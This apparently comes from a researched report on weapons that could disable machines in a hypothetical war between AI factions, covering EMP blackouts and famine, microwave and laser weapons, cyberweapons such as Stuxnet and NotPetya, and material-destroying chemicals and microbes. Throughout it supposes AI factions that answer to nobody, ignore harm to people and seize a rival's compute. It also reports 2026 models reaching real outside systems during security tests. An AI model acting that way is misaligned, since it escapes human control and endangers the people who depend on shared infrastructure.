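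As with the invented blackout weapon, the death toll depends mostly on how long the power stays off. At 574 deaths a day, a year-long blackout would kill about 210,000 people. The *Washington Examiner* article also reports a claim that a blackout of that length would kill more than 200 million, roughly a thousand times as many. Nearly all of those deaths would have to come from shortages that a one-day blackout doesn't cause.

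The 90 percent claim therefore requires a blackout that covers the whole country and lasts about a year. EPRI's results suggest that a single explosion would not black out the whole country, so neighboring regions could send food and generators. The results are weaker evidence against a year-long blackout, because EPRI's recovery times assume protection that utilities may not have installed. On this evidence, a death toll of 90 percent from one explosion looks very unlikely. EPRI's results don't settle what dozens of explosions over a continent would do, and an AI faction might want to set off that many to destroy a rival's scattered machines.

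### From lost power to lost harvests

Water would be one of the first problems, because pumps and treatment plants need electricity and electronic controls. San Diego County had a similar problem on a small scale in November 1999, when radar from a ship 25 miles offshore jammed the wireless controls of its water system. Technicians had to drive out and turn the valves by hand to protect an aqueduct that carried 825 million gallons a day. They could do this because only a few sites had failed and they still had working trucks, phones and fuel.

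Medicine would run short over the following days and weeks. Insulin and many vaccines need refrigeration. Hospital generators need diesel deliveries, but filling stations and fuel depots use electric pumps. The Commission points out that natural gas normally reaches power plants just as they need it, through a supply system that depends on electronics, so a failure in either the gas system or the grid can keep the other from restarting.

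Food takes longest to run out, and shortages of it could cause the most deaths. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models how harvests would change if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. It fits a statistical model to maps of current yields, fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate, then removes the inputs that depend on industry. In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their tractors and about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticides, but no electric irrigation. After that, the stocks are gone, and people and animals do the farm work.

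| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

These four crops supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. The losses are largest where farming is most industrial, reaching 75 percent in parts of Central Europe, while Africa loses about 26 percent on average. The real losses would probably be worse, because the model leaves out factors such as seed supply. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year. An earlier study, which used preindustrial yields, estimated a 60 percent fall.

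A 48 percent loss of yield wouldn't starve 48 percent of people, because much of today's corn and soybean crop feeds animals. World food reserves would also last four to seven months, or 33 to 58 percent of a year, which is about the size of the first year's shortfall. The world might therefore, in principle, have enough food until the second year. The hard part in the first year would be moving it. Without transport, a city could starve within months even if there were grain in silos a few hundred kilometers away. The model simply assumes that some transport keeps working.

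A loss on this scale could kill more people worldwide than live in the United States, even though the model does not support a 90 percent death toll there. But the scenario is a global collapse, which one pulse would not cause. Moersdorf and colleagues have in mind many warheads in a nuclear war, or another cause such as an extreme solar storm. If a pulse blacked out only one major farming region, the harm could still spread through trade. In the global case, *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* estimates that most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports.

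### A shielded data center and an unshielded town

Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. According to Vermeer, windowless metal siding cuts the field tenfold, while concrete or masonry gives less but still useful protection. Large data centers often resemble these windowless metal buildings. Inside one, a centimeter of wire that would pick up 500 volts in the open would pick up 50. US military standards for protected buildings require a reduction of about ten thousand times, which would leave 0.05 volts.

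The weak points are where something has to pass through the walls. Glass optical fiber doesn't conduct the pulse, but power cables do, so they need filters and surge protectors. Cooling equipment often stands outside the walls, and a site with its own gas turbines still depends on a pipeline. To keep running after a pulse, a data center would need shielding, protected cooling, and either a large store of fuel or a power source that needs no deliveries.

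An AI faction could build shielding for at least its most important machines. A town is more exposed, with miles of overhead wire, unstaffed substations, and water controls in metal boxes designed only to keep out rain. Vermeer expects the grid to be easier to disrupt than computers inside buildings. He warns that a government that used EMP against a rogue AI could cripple the systems people need to survive while the AI kept operating with shielded robots and backups.

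Shielding can turn a machine-selective weapon into one that mainly harms people. Suppose a pulse disables 40 percent of a faction's compute and causes a long blackout that kills 30,000 people (the numbers are invented). If the faction then shields its sites and protects their power and cooling, the same pulse disables only 2 percent of its compute. The blackout still kills 30,000 people if the public grid remains unprotected.

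An attacker would have much less reason to fire such a weapon, and would have other reasons not to. The pulse would also hit any machines the attacker had in the same region, and short-range microwave weapons could target a single building instead. Vermeer points out that a nuclear explosion over another country would look like the start of a nuclear war, and the reply might be ordinary warheads on cities.

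A rival's shielding deters an attack only if the attacker knows about it and believes it works. If Vermeer is right that no one can predict the damage without setting off a pulse, a desperate faction might try it. The faction might also target the public grid rather than the shielded computers. Chip factories, transformer plants and their workers' homes mostly draw on that grid, so a pulse that left every data center running could still stop a rival from replacing its machines.

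## Microwave and laser weapons

A faction might use a high-power microwave weapon to shut down one building without blacking out the region around it. The weapon sends out short, intense bursts of radio energy, at frequencies from tens of megahertz into the gigahertz range (RF Globalnet, 2025). The bursts do to electronics roughly what a nuclear EMP does, but they need no nuclear explosion, and the operator can aim them. A laser weapon burns its target with light. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), microwaves could cover a wider area than a laser's narrow beam, so they might work better against swarms of drones.

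### How microwaves disable electronics

Microwave energy can enter a machine through antennas and sensors, which are built to receive signals (the "front door"), or through seams, gaps and cables that pick it up unintentionally (the "back door"). Designers can close many of the gaps, but a drone steered by radio needs its antenna.

The effect of a microwave pulse on a computer depends on how much energy reaches its circuits. A weak pulse may turn a 0 into a 1, causing a program to give a wrong answer or crash. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Effects of High-Power Microwave Pulses on Electronic Systems* summarizes some research on when this happens. A stronger pulse may freeze the machine until someone switches it off and on again, and an even stronger one can permanently burn out parts of a chip.

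A temporary fault is much worse for a drone than for a server. If a drone's controls fail for two seconds, it may hit the ground, even though its chips would have recovered, whereas a server with the same fault restarts. Tests against drones therefore probably overstate what the same weapon would do to a data center.

A microwave beam weakens quickly with distance because it spreads out. At ten times the distance, the same energy covers a hundred times the area, so each square meter receives 1 percent as much. A larger antenna can make the beam narrower but can't stop it from spreading.

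A metal enclosure shields its contents because incoming waves move charges in the metal, which produce waves that cancel most of the field inside. Holes weaken the shielding only if they are large enough compared with the wavelength. The perforated metal screen in a microwave oven's door lets light out but holds back the 12-centimeter waves that cook the food.

Shielding and distance can substitute for each other as protection. Suppose a weapon could upset an unprotected server 3 kilometers away. If the server stood behind metal siding that cut the field tenfold, which is Vermeer's estimate for EMP, the weapon would have to come within 300 meters. The range would perhaps be slightly longer, since microwaves pass through smaller gaps than most of an EMP does. A military-grade shield that cut the field by a factor of ten thousand would reduce the range to 30 centimeters, making the weapon useless.

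### Tests and claims

The test most relevant to a war over compute took place on October 16, 2012, when a missile called CHAMP flew over a test range in Utah and aimed microwaves at seven buildings. According to Physics Today's *Boeing and US Air Force test microwave missile* (2012), it shut down all the electronics in them, including the cameras recording the test. An engineering technician quoted in Steele's *Military Warfare Changes with Defeat of Electronic Targets*, an official Air Force account, called it the first operational test of this type of weapon. Boeing (2012), which developed the missile with the Air Force, claimed "little to no collateral damage." Breaking Defense's *New Air Force Missile Turns Out Lights With Raytheon Microwave Tech* (2012) describes rows of desktop computers in an unoccupied building, so the test provided no direct evidence of how the weapon affects people.

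A missile avoids the range problem by carrying the weapon to the target, but the generator then has to be small enough to fly. Scientific American's *High-Power Microwave Weapons Start to Look Like Dead-End* identified the hard part as getting a generator that small to produce a pulse that can pick out one target and still be strong enough when it arrives.

Drones have since become an easier target for the technology. On April 5, 2023, the US Air Force's THOR, a system that fits in a shipping container, brought down a drone swarm in New Mexico. The official account, Rogers's *AFRL conducts swarm technology demonstration*, mentions "numerous drones" but does not give their number or the range. The War Zone's *THOR Microwave Anti-Drone System Downs Swarms In Test* describes THOR as a short-range defense for a single site. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*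 (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports the British government's announcement that an army radio-wave weapon had hit several drones at once.

The most detailed results come from a manufacturer, Epirus (2025), which reported that its Leonidas system disabled all 61 drones it targeted in Indiana on August 26, 2025, including 49 with a single pulse. In another trial, an audience member chose one of two drones flying close together, and Leonidas brought it down without bringing down the other. Axios, the only news outlet present, confirmed in *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) that waves of drones fell. However, Epirus had arranged the event as a sales demonstration.

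Scoles, in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, reports that an Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a demonstration in June 2026. The Pentagon has since picked Leonidas and three lasers for a trial at US bases, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*. Service members will operate the weapons for a year, which should be more informative than another demonstration.

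The publicly claimed ranges are short. The Chinese state-owned company Norinco claims more than 3 kilometers for its truck-mounted Hurricane 3000, against up to 2 kilometers for Leonidas, according to The Star's *China’s powerful new microwave weapon system can destroy drone swarms within 3km* (2026). Chinese state television showed a microwave weapon in army drills that October, but Feng (2026), in *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*, does not report how many drones were hit. Reliability may also be a problem. Datenna (2026), a company that tracks Chinese technology, found that nearly 30 percent of recent patents in the field refer to breakdowns in two of the frequency bands.

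In November 2026, Ejderha, a microwave weapon made by the Turkish company Aselsan, reportedly disabled 51 drones at once. *Defense firm's EMP 'Dragon' weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously* (Morales, 2026) presents it as a defense against drones that operators steer through a thin optical fiber. Jamming can't stop these drones because they have no radio link, but microwaves can still reach their circuits through wiring and gaps in the casing.

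The official and commercial accounts agree well enough to establish that microwaves can bring down ordinary drones at short range. They are much weaker evidence of how microwaves affect shielded equipment.

### What the beams do to people

A microwave pulse can disrupt a circuit without hurting a person because the circuit reacts to the pulse's peak power, while the main danger to the body is heat, which depends on the average power. Suppose each pulse delivers 100 kilowatts per square meter, lasts a millionth of a second and repeats 100 times a second (all invented figures). The average is then 10 watts per square meter, about 1 percent of strong sunlight.

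The real figures are mostly secret. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2018 that classification makes public study of these programs "problematic" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS*, 2018). Someone standing under a swarm would probably be safe from the beam, though perhaps not from the falling drones. Someone right in front of the antenna could be in real danger, because the beam is much more intense at close range.

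The US military has also built a microwave weapon for use on people. The Active Denial System emits a 95-gigahertz beam for several seconds at a time. The outer 0.4 millimeters of skin absorb most of the energy at that frequency, and the pain makes people move away. *A Narrative Summary and Independent Assessment of the Active Denial System* (Kenny, Ziskin and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the safety research for the military office that paid for it. People fled when their skin reached about 44°C, while second-degree burns begin at about 58°C.

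Field demonstrations in 2005 and 2006 exposed volunteers 2,850 times, and four of them got small blisters that needed no treatment. But the safety margin depends on the operator. In April 2007 a crew used the wrong power and duration settings for the distance, and an airman suffered second-degree burns over about 8 percent of his body.

The term "microwave weapon" covers two nearly opposite devices, one used against electronics and one that heats skin. Norinco hopes to sell its microwave technology for both purposes. An attacker trying to capture a data center might use the skin-heating kind to drive guards away from the gate, but the beam wouldn't reach anyone behind a solid wall.

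### Lasers and the ban on blinding

A laser weapon holds its beam on one spot until the material burns or melts. According to claims reported in *China unveils man-portable anti-drone laser that can burn through a drone* (James, 2026), the Chinese Lijian III weighs 25 kilograms, has a power of about 2 kilowatts and can burn through a drone 500 meters away in four seconds. The *Defense Primer* cites analysts who believe that lasers of about 100 kilowatts could stop rockets, artillery shells and small boats, and that lasers of about 300 kilowatts could stop some cruise missiles.

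A beam that burns through a drone would also burn a person. Eyes are far more vulnerable than skin because the lens focuses laser light onto a tiny spot on the retina. Ordinary laser pointers stay below 5 milliwatts for this reason, and a 2-kilowatt beam is 400,000 times as powerful. Many laser weapons use infrared light, which is invisible, so people don't blink or look away. A beam that misses its target continues past it, and shiny surfaces can reflect some of it toward bystanders.

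Armies have built lasers to blind people. Norinco made about 22 of one such weapon, the ZM-87, which reportedly also damaged cameras and rangefinders. On October 13, 1995, a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against blinding lasers. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, by the Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996), describes the protocol's origins. The protocol took effect in 1998, and Norinco stopped making the ZM-87 in 2000. By 2018, 109 countries had agreed to the protocol.

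The protocol prohibits only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, including those that also have other combat uses. It doesn't prohibit a laser designed to burn drones or ruin their cameras, even if it sometimes blinds a person by accident. The operator must still take feasible precautions to avoid blinding people.

A laser destroys eyes at far lower intensities than it needs to destroy a drone, so it does not selectively harm machines. Like a rifle, it spares people only if the operator aims at something else.

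### How well the label fits microwave weapons

Pulsed microwave weapons are probably the clearest case of machine selectivity among weapons that do physical damage. High-altitude EMP also spares bodies but is far less precise. A microwave weapon with a range of 3 kilometers can reach at most 28 square kilometers, and only where it has a clear line of sight. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one nuclear explosion would cover about 3,500 times that area at near-peak strength.

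The short range reduces the risk to bystanders but makes attacks more difficult. To attack a rival with compute at a hundred sites, a faction would have to get close to each one, past any defenses. Shielding would make each attack harder still, and some of the disabled machines would work again after a restart.

Satellites would be tempting targets, as they are for EMP. *Up to 100 gigawatts* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have described devices with outputs of up to 100 gigawatts, and that such weapons could threaten networks like Starlink. But a beam is nearly 28,000 times weaker at 500 kilometers than at 3 kilometers, unless the attacker narrows it with a larger antenna.

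### When the machine keeps someone alive

If a microwave pulse disabled an airliner's flight controls, the passengers might die within minutes. Their deaths would count as indirect, while anyone the wreck crushed on the ground would be a direct death. The weapon would still be machine-selective by definition, and nobody on board would care. (Airliners have some protection, since regulators require them to tolerate strong radar beams.)

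Such an accident is more likely to come from misidentification. Even a weapon that is harmless to people can hit the wrong machine. Scoles describes how US border officers fired a laser near Fort Bliss, Texas, in February 2026 at what may have been a party balloon. They had not coordinated with the aviation authorities, who closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to the border agency.

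Hospital equipment can fail at low levels of radio energy. In *Interference by new-generation mobile phones on critical care medical equipment*, phone signals disturbed 26 of 61 devices, usually from a few centimeters away, but one ventilator had a hazardous fault with a two-watt signal 3 meters away. Sensitivity varies between models. In *Effects of mobile phone use on specific intensive care unit devices* (Hans and Kapadia, 2008), phones about 30 centimeters from a ventilator had no effect on it, although a syringe pump delivered the wrong volume. A microwave weapon that can bring down drones emits far more than two watts. Nurses can keep a patient breathing with a hand-squeezed bag, but if a pulse stopped every ventilator on a ward, there might not be enough nurses to do this for every patient.

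Implants make it even harder to separate disabling a machine from injuring a person, because the machine is inside the body. *Electromagnetic Interference in the Modern Era* describes a test of three models of implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm. The defibrillators lay partly submerged in salt water near mobile phones. One model stopped pacing, and the others gave unnecessary shocks. This happened only within about 6 centimeters, but the source was a phone, not a weapon.

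Losing a water pump would leave people more time to respond, because storage tanks could supply a town for perhaps a day. Public tests have concentrated on drones and computers, so the effect on pumps has to be inferred. The motor is mostly copper and steel and would probably survive, but the electronics that control it might not. Workers might run the pump by hand, as technicians did with San Diego's valves in 1999, or fetch a new controller from a neighboring town that still had power. If the attacker hit only one pumping station, quite possibly nobody would die. If it sent a missile like CHAMP to every station in the region, the neighboring towns would have no spare controllers to lend, and people would face much the same water shortage as after a high-altitude EMP.

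## Cyberweapons

A cyberweapon is software that harms a computer or whatever the computer controls. It can travel over a network, so unlike a microwave weapon, it doesn't have to get within a few kilometers of each target. It needs no explosives, and an AI faction could write and send it without human help. The attacker can deny responsibility and may be able to capture compute instead of wrecking it. For these reasons, a war between AI systems would probably begin with cyberattacks. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks cyberattacks and biological weapons as the most worrying AI-enhanced weapons in the near term, partly because both rely so much on software.

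The speed and deniability of cyberweapons are easy to exaggerate. Software crosses a connected network in seconds, but it may need months to reach a machine that has no connection to the internet. In 2020, the US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of cyberattacks, and a comment quoted by CyberScoop described such operations as "not quite as deniable" as their backers might have hoped. The charges came three years after the worst of the attacks, which would be too late to matter in a short war. But a faction under attack would have few suspects and wouldn't need to meet a court's standard of proof.

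### Theft, stoppage, breakage and capture

Some cyberattacks steal or corrupt data. An AI faction's most valuable data would probably be its models, the files of numbers that training produces. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the victim loses the model's secrecy but no computing power. Corruption could be worse, because an altered model might seem to run normally while making bad decisions.

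Other attacks stop a system by erasing or locking its software. The chips survive, and the owner can usually restore everything from clean copies within days or weeks. An attack can also break machinery, such as pumps and motors, through the equipment that controls it. That damage lasts until someone repairs or replaces the machine.

Capturing compute is worth more to the attacker than any of these. Suppose two factions have 100 units of compute each. If one destroys 30 of its rival's units, it leads by 100 to 70. If it captures them instead, it leads by 130 to 70. It would have to destroy about 46 units to get the same ratio. Capture is also better for people nearby, since the attacker wants the site's power and cooling to keep working.

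A data center captured remotely is hard to hold because the owner still controls the building and can cut the power. An open seizure might last only minutes. A hidden attacker that used only a small share of the machines could keep access longer but gain less.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet is the best-known cyberweapon aimed at machinery. Its apparent target was Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Ordinary breakage, at up to 10 percent a year, would explain only about 220 replacements in three months. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but unproven explanation for the rest. The plant's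 output of enriched uranium rose over the same period, so the attack was at most a setback.

Stuxnet also spread well beyond Natanz. By mid-November 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 44,000 infections, or about 44 for every centrifuge lost, according to EBSCO's *Stuxnet (Computer Virus)*. Almost 60 percent of the infections were in Iran and 1,600 were in the United States. Most of the infected machines were barely harmed, because Stuxnet was designed to attack only when it found a particular set of industrial equipment.

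NotPetya, malware that struck on June 27, 2017, spread beyond its target, Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but SecurityWeek reports that it was a wiper and that victims were unlikely to recover their files even if they paid. The attackers got in mainly through a Ukrainian company's tax software. Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M* reports more than 12,500 infected machines in Ukraine, and infections in 64 other countries by the end of the day.

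In an account in OODA Loop, the security chief of the shipping company Maersk said NotPetya hit every company doing business in Ukraine at the time. Maersk lost nearly all its computer systems worldwide, at a cost of about $300 million. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the snack maker Mondelez $188 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative could trace nearly half of that in public figures.

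Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread beyond their targets, but only Stuxnet was selective about what it damaged. On each new machine, it looked for specific equipment before acting, whereas NotPetya destroyed data wherever it could. NotPetya also entered through software that companies of every kind used.

To make Stuxnet selective, its makers would have needed details of the plant's equipment that even the international inspectors didn't have, and the attack might have done nothing if Iran had bought parts from other suppliers. A faction in a hurry might not try to be so selective. But racks of AI chips look very different from a hospital's desktop computers, so software that spared the hospital might need less espionage than Stuxnet did.

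A faction indifferent to human harm would also have a selfish reason to be careful. NotPetya hit the Russian energy company Rosneft, even though the United States holds Russian officers responsible for the attack. A faction could easily hit its own machines in the same way if they ran the same software as its rival's. Once it had protected its machines, however, it could release the weapon without worrying about where it spread.

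### AI hacking ability in late 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and treated finding software flaws separately from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262 percent above it. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage for such searches, so the organizations may have found more partly because they looked harder.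 In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Newer models have since gone well beyond this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, and in April Mythos Preview became the first to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended one. Two OpenAI models have now solved a much harder test called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

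| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Typical time | Typical cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test, and a British minister said officials hadn't expected a model to solve it until 2027. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models carried out original security research that AISI hadn't seen from earlier models. But the simulated company had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Zero Energy simulates a research company's IT network, so the result is weak evidence that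 the same models could break a turbine.

OpenAI gives both models its highest rating for hacking, "Critical." Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model with this rating, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

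Attacks outside the laboratory are cruder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks are fast and cheap but easy to detect, and they exploit no new weaknesses. People chose the targets. AI systems came closest to attacking on their own in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

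### What defenders gain

The ability to find a flaw is just as useful to someone who wants to fix it. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month in 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also describes a British project in which AI found hundreds of possible problems in live government systems. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems under attack and can monitor and change them. Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, reports that adding AI defenders to simulated networks cut attackers' success rate from 100 percent to between 0 and 55 percent.

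The NCSC's Dave Chismon is less optimistic about the near term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an AI a clear signal to learn from, while defense has no such signal. Defenders also have to work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage they wanted to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action, which slows the work.

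Chismon writes about companies and governments, and much of his argument wouldn't apply to an AI faction that answered to nobody. Such a faction could repair its own machines at once and accept an occasional outage, but hospitals and water companies couldn't, because a mistake might hurt someone. As with shielding against EMP, the factions might be well protected while the systems people depend on stayed vulnerable.

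### Whether a cyberwar would spare people

If two AI factions used only their own software, networks and power stations, they could hack each other for months and people might hardly notice. The danger to people comes from the systems they share with the factions.

NotPetya spread through shared software to Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system that had nothing to do with the conflict in Ukraine. Its two hospitals lost access to patient histories and laboratory records, and its staff went a week without the clinical computer system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Russian hackers charged in 2017 malware attack against Pennsylvania health system*. *Companies still hobbled from fearsome cyberattack* (Bajak and Satter, 2017) reports that Heritage Valley couldn't offer laboratory or imaging services at 14 community sites, and delays like these can cause deaths indirectly.

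Cyberweapons also harm organizations whose computers they never infect. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that NotPetya's disruption spread from the companies it hit to their customers, amplifying the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. The study measured financial losses, but a hospital with only one supplier of a drug would be vulnerable in the same way.

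Electricity is the most dangerous resource for humans and AI systems to share. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to nearly 230,000 people in Ukraine. The equipment still worked, so crews restored power within hours, mainly by operating switches by hand. An attack that wrecked large transformers could cause a blackout as long and deadly as one from a high-altitude EMP. An AI faction trying to shut down a well-defended data center might find the local electric utility much easier to hack.

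Keeping software flaws secret creates a further risk. A faction that discovers a flaw in common software can report it, which protects everyone including its rival, or save it for an attack. If it saves the flaw, every hospital that uses the software stays exposed, and the rival may find the same flaw and use it first. Factions at war would have far fewer reasons to publish fixes than companies have in peacetime.

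Samuel Martin's report includes a fictional scenario, "Cascading Collapse", in which a virus aimed at one country's financial services spreads through AI systems that share the same underlying models. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. Damage could hardly have spread this way in 2017. If hospitals, banks and a faction's own machines all ran copies of the same model, a weapon against that model could disable them together.

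### When hacking is not enough

Cyberattacks that only erase software do little lasting damage to compute. A faction might lose 60 percent of its working machines on the first day and have nearly all of them back within a month. This is good for bystanders if the war stops there. But the attacker would know its advantage was temporary, and it might use the time to destroy the buildings that house the machines.

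A failed cyberattack could also lead to a physical attack, especially if the rival kept its most important computers off every network. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025, some 15 years after the Stuxnet cyberattack there, but the long gap and the war's many other causes make this weak evidence that failed cyberattacks lead to bombing. A faction could instead try another cyberattack for a few hundred dollars, whereas a missile would reveal the attacker and invite a missile in return. Failure would therefore push a faction toward physical attack mainly when it was running out of time, for example because its rival was adding compute faster.

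The losing side might be the first to use explosives. If a faction lost control of a data center to the enemy and couldn't cut the power, bombing its own building might be the only way to stop the enemy from using the machines.

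## Chemicals, microbes and self-replicating machines that attack materials

A faction could try using chemicals or microbes, as well as explosives, to ruin machines that hackers can't reach. Metal corrodes, fuel goes bad, and some microbes slowly digest plastics and paint. The weapon would be meant to speed up one of these processes. If the chemical or microbe were harmless to people, the weapon would be machine-selective.

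In the 1990s, the US military looked into weapons that attack materials. It wanted "non-lethal" options for peacekeeping and riots, where soldiers might need to stop a truck without killing the driver.

### What the United States explored

The US National Research Council's 2003 report *An Assessment of Non-Lethal Weapons Science and Technology* reviewed the Army's decades of research on chemicals that damage equipment, including ones that corrode metal, make materials brittle, or spoil fuel and lubricants. The Army ended its main program when governments adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention in the early 1990s, and the details were still classified a decade later. Interest in non-lethal weapons as a whole kept growing, however, and the Pentagon set up a Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate in 1996.

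In 2001, the directorate asked the National Academies to study new technologies. Its request included Navy and Air Force proposals for research on microorganisms that quickly break down metals, fuels, paving or synthetic materials, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon denies developing bioweapons that attack machines* (2002). The military was already studying such microbes for peaceful uses, such as stripping paint from aircraft and cleaning up toxic spills.

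The Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, publicized the proposals. CounterPunch's *Documents Prove Pentagon Violated Bioweapons Act* (2002) reported that the Justice Department had received three of them, from the Naval Research Laboratory, an Air Force laboratory and the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. The headline goes too far, because a research proposal doesn't show that anybody built a weapon. The Pentagon denied developing one.

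Boyd (2002) reported in *Report Calls for Development of Nonlethal Weapons* that the committee mainly urged the military to give non-lethal weapons a higher priority. The committee saw high potential in chemicals that stop vehicles. But the National Academies also said that several promising chemicals had been kept out of consideration because no one had worked out how to get an agent into the air intake of a moving vehicle or boat. The directorate had a budget of only $500,000 to find new ideas. The committee found the effectiveness of non-lethal weapons of all types "poorly understood in almost every dimension."

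Military planners also seem to have been unenthusiastic. In 2000 they reviewed 45 non-lethal technologies and picked 12 for development. These included slippery coatings and nanoparticles, which the Army thought might disturb combustion in engines, but no corrosives or microbes.

### How well such agents would work against computers

A data center would be harder to attack this way than a truck. Large sites filter their air because ordinary dust and pollution shorten the life of electronics, and many of the newest AI racks are cooled by liquid in closed pipes. An agent released outdoors would mostly stay there, where people would be more exposed to it than the servers.

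These agents are also slow. If 10 percent of a faction's machines failed each year, as in the earlier invented example, and corrosion doubled that rate, the faction would lose an extra tenth of its machines in a year. A successful cyberattack could stop more than that in an afternoon. Slow damage also gives the victim time to notice it, clean the equipment and order replacements. Microbes would probably be even less effective, since they need moisture and food, and server rooms have little of either.

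Chemicals that eat through metal or plastic quickly will usually burn skin and lungs too. An attacker who wanted to avoid injuring people would therefore have to use a weaker chemical, which would act too slowly to matter much in a war.

This problem is smaller for microbes, because an organism that digests plastic need not infect anyone. But it might spread, and hospitals, farms and ambulances use the same plastics and fuels as data centers. A microbe that spoiled diesel would spoil it for all of them. It could cause large indirect harm, much as a long blackout does, even if it harmed no one directly.

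On this evidence, a faction with cyberweapons or microwave weapons would have little use for corrosives or material-eating microbes. The evidence is thin, though, because the best test results are presumably secret.

### A gap in the law

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing or acquiring biological weapons. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), by the US security nonprofit NTI, describes the treaty's definition of these weapons as broad and based on intent, so whether an organism counts as a weapon depends on why someone has it. The definition doesn't mention a particular kind of victim, so it covers a microbe meant to destroy an enemy's fuel as well as one meant to make soldiers ill. The treaty allows a company to use the same fuel-destroying microbe to clean up an oil spill.

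Government Executive reported more cautiously in 2002 that some experts read the treaty this way. American law is clearer, because the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act expressly includes organisms that damage equipment, supplies or materials. An earlier article in CounterPunch (2002) notes that developing them can bring federal criminal and civil penalties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals through its action on life processes. A substance that wrecked engines but had no effect on living things would fall outside that definition. Marine Corps lawyers told the National Research Council's committee that chemicals without an inherent toxic effect were apparently allowed, as were some uses against equipment.

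The gap may be wider than that, because the convention also permits military uses of a poisonous chemical that don't depend on its toxicity. Without this exception, armies could not keep some rocket fuels. A government might argue that it was using a corrosive only to damage metal, but other governments might not accept this if the fumes had killed a few dozen people.

These treaties bind governments, and an AI faction would not be a party to them. Governments also struggle to enforce the biological treaty against each other. According to NTI, the treaty's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of a verification mechanism. The law could still help by discouraging governments from building up stockpiles and test data that a faction might steal. Humans who helped a faction would remain subject to criminal law for as long as there were courts to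 apply it.

### Software, robots and molecular machines

A corrosive gets used up, but a microbe can multiply, and engineers have long wondered what would happen if machines could do the same. The phrase "self-replicating machine" can refer to three very different things:

| What makes copies | Does it exist? | What it needs |
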